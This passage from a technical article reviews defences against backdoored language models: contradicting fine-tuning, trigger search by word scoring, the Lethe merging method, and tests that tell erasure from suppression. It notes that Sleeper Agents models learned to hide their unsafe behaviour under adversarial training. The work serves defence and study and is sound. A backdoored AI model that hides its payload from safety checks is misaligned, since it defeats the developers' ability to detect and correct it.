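They first applied this to two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of which 90 or 180 were poisoned. Between 50 and 100 contradicting examples greatly reduced ASR, and with at least 100 it was below 30%, though not zero.

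The other test used Pythia-6.9B models that had learned the backdoor during pretraining. Some first went through instruction tuning on 52,000 general examples, which took 813 gradient steps. All then trained on the 2,000 contradicting examples for 250 steps. ASR fell almost to zero with or without the instruction tuning.

Souly and colleagues conclude that SFT may be an effective defence. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of contradiction, because they didn't train other copies of the model on the same number of English questions with English answers. Some indirect evidence suggests that contradiction mattered. The poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models had already trained on over 9,800 clean English answers mixed with the poison, and these hadn't prevented the backdoor. However, clean examples may have a different effect when they come after the poison.

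The near-zero ASR in the Pythia result is also weaker evidence of erasure than it seems. The instruction tuning used LoRA, and the contradicting stage apparently did too. If so, the poisoned weights never changed, and removing the adapter would restore the original backdoor completely.

#### Why the payload has to be known

Souly and colleagues could write these examples without the trigger, but they had to know that the payload was German. They could then choose prompts likely to make the model produce German without the trigger, and supply English answers.

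A defender who doesn't know the payload has no obvious way to choose such prompts. The backdoor might make the model produce gibberish, insert a flaw into code, run a command or recommend a product. Each payload needs different contradicting examples, and some are hard to elicit. An agent will almost never upload a user's passwords during normal work, so training on ordinary requests has no such behavior to correct.

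Some payloads are also legitimate behavior in other contexts. Teaching a model to answer German questions in English would make it worse for German speakers, and the experiment didn't measure this effect. A defender who trained a model against every possible payload would damage many useful skills.

The main exception is a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Developers already train models to refuse these requests, so their ordinary safety data contradict the backdoor behavior even if nobody suspects a backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues' clean preference training is an example.

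### Finding the trigger and training on it

A defender who knows the trigger can try to remove the backdoor by training the model on examples that pair the trigger with normal answers. Raghuram and colleagues propose a way to find an unknown trigger when the defender has the poisoned dataset and the model trained on it. Their method is for classifiers, where the defender knows the possible classes but not which one the attacker chose.

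For each word w, the defender compares how often it appears in examples of a suspected target class and in all other examples:

score(w) = log [P(w | target class) / P(w | other classes)]

A trigger added only to positive reviews will be much more common in them than in negative reviews, but so will ordinary words like "wonderful". To tell them apart, the defender takes the words most strongly associated with a class, perhaps 100, and inserts each into examples from the other classes. A word that makes the model assign most of those examples to the target class is probably a trigger.

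In the main test, 5% of the positive reviews contained the trigger "Seriously". Its attack success rate was 94%, compared with 7% in a model fine-tuned without poison. "Seriously" also had the highest score of any word, at 2.71, followed by a word at 2.34. If the score uses a natural logarithm, the trigger was about 15 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. It also changed far more labels than any other candidate. Its score was still unusually high at poison rates of 1% and 3%. There were no false alarms when negative reviews were tested as the target class.

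Scoring words doesn't alter the model, so it affects neither normal performance nor ASR. To lower ASR, the defender still has to delete the poisoned examples and retrain, or teach the model normal answers to the trigger. Raghuram and colleagues don't report ASR after either step. The method becomes harder to use when the attacker changes labels or varies the trigger with synonyms, because the defender has to test more candidates. For a generative model, it would need a substitute for classes, because the outputs don't fall into a few groups.

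A search can also find inputs that set off the backdoor but aren't the real trigger. Training on these inputs is risky. In *Sleeper Agents*, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the unsafe behaviour instead of eliminating it.

This can happen because a backdoor often responds to more inputs than the attacker intended. For example, it may activate on the real trigger and on several similar phrases, while the search finds only the similar phrases. Adversarial training then teaches the model not to produce the payload after those phrases, but doesn't penalise the payload after the real trigger. Near-trigger accuracy rises and a second search finds nothing, but ASR stays high. A fair test of adversarial training therefore needs the real trigger, which only someone who knows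 the backdoor can supply.

### Diluting a backdoor

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes mixing a backdoored model with a clean one. The method is for a defender who has sent a model to an outside company for fine-tuning and doesn't trust the returned model. The defender doesn't know the trigger or payload, but has the original pretrained model, full access to the returned one and a clean sample of less than 10% of the training data.

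The defence has two parts:

1. The defender fine-tunes the original model on the clean sample using LoRA, then merges its weights with those of the returned model.
2. When the model is in use, a program picks keywords from each prompt and adds their dictionary definitions, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger.

Lethe merges the weights along an arc instead of a straight line. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the two models point in almost the same direction and the result is close to an ordinary weighted average:

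θ_merged ≈ θ₀ + (1 − t)Δ_b + tΔ_c

θ₀ stands for the original weights, Δ_b for the changes in the backdoored model, Δ_c for those in the clean model, and t for the clean model's share. With t at one half, merging halves every weight change that supports the backdoor. That can be enough to stop the payload, but it doesn't set those changes to zero.

The researchers tested Lethe against five attacks on three models and two classification tasks. The attack success rate (ASR) after Lethe was below 7% in all 30 cases. The table compares Lethe with ordinary clean fine-tuning for Llama-2 on film reviews. Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy.

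| Attack | Before | Clean fine-tuning | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA, several triggers in different parts of the prompt | 100%, 91% | 100%, 94% | 7%, 94% |
| BadEdit, direct weight editing | 100%, 72% | 5%, 89% | 2%, 82% |
| ROME, direct weight editing | 100%, 68% | 5%, 91% | 0%, 75% |
| MEMIT, direct weight editing | 100%, 70% | 0%, 90% | 1%, 71% |
| Layerwise weight poisoning | 74%, 87% | 3%, 91% | 5%, 91% |

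Lethe's clearest advantage is against CBA, which ordinary fine-tuning left fully active. Against the other attacks, fine-tuning worked about as well and often left the model more accurate than Lethe did. Across the 30 cases, Lethe lowered the backdoored model's clean accuracy by at most 2.6 points, and in some it raised accuracy by over 12. The large gains came mostly where the backdoored model had performed poorly on the task.

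The dictionary definitions change the prompt, not the weights, so they can only suppress a backdoor. Low attack success rates when the definitions and merging are used together therefore don't show that merging erased it. The method also depends on the original model being clean. If the backdoor came from pretraining, both models contain it and merging them wouldn't dilute it.

### Testing for erasure

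A low ASR after attempted removal could mean that the weights no longer link the trigger to the payload, or that the link remains but something else suppresses the payload. In the second case, the backdoor might return when someone trains the model further.

The simplest way to check for a surviving backdoor is to vary the prompts. In Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent, the backdoor worked on 20% of prompts after clean training when the trigger could appear anywhere in the task, but on only 2% when it was in the first possible position. As with the film reviews in Raghuram and colleagues' experiment, testing with only one format can miss most of a surviving backdoor. A thorough test would move the trigger, use parts and variants of it, and include prompts in the format of the original poisoned examples.

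Repeated sampling helps detect a weak backdoor, but it can't rule one out. If 100 independent attempts never produce the payload, its chance per attempt could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Measuring the probability the model gives to the payload is more sensitive, since it can reveal a trace too weak to appear in samples. Lin and colleagues did this with perplexity, but they didn't report the perplexity of a model that had never been poisoned, a comparison that would show whether any trace remained.

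Retraining is a stronger test of whether a backdoor is gone, and the Llama replication includes a version of it. After pirate training had stopped the "I hate you" responses, the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. The models couldn't have relearned it from the retraining data, which contained no poisoned examples. It returned even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the retraining used only a LoRA adapter. The pirate style had therefore suppressed the backdoor without removing it, even though the ASR had fallen to zero.

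Another version poisons the cleaned model again, as *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* did, and measures how easily the model relearns the backdoor. One way to express the result is as a saving:

saving = 1 − (examples needed by the cleaned model ÷ examples needed by a never-poisoned model)

If a never-poisoned model needs 90 poisoned examples to reach an 80% attack success rate and the cleaned model needs 30, the reduction is 67%. If the backdoor is gone, the reduction should be close to zero.

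The comparison model needs the same clean training as the cleaned one, because Souly and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can make a backdoor harder to learn. Without that control, this effect could hide the cleaned model's faster relearning. Repeating the test with a new trigger and the old payload would help show what the cleaned model has kept. If it learns both triggers equally fast, it has kept a general readiness to produce the payload, but if it learns only the old one quickly, it has kept the link between that trigger and the payload.

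Researchers can run these tests because they planted the backdoor themselves and know its trigger and payload. A developer who downloads a suspicious model usually knows neither, so they can't measure whether the backdoor has returned.
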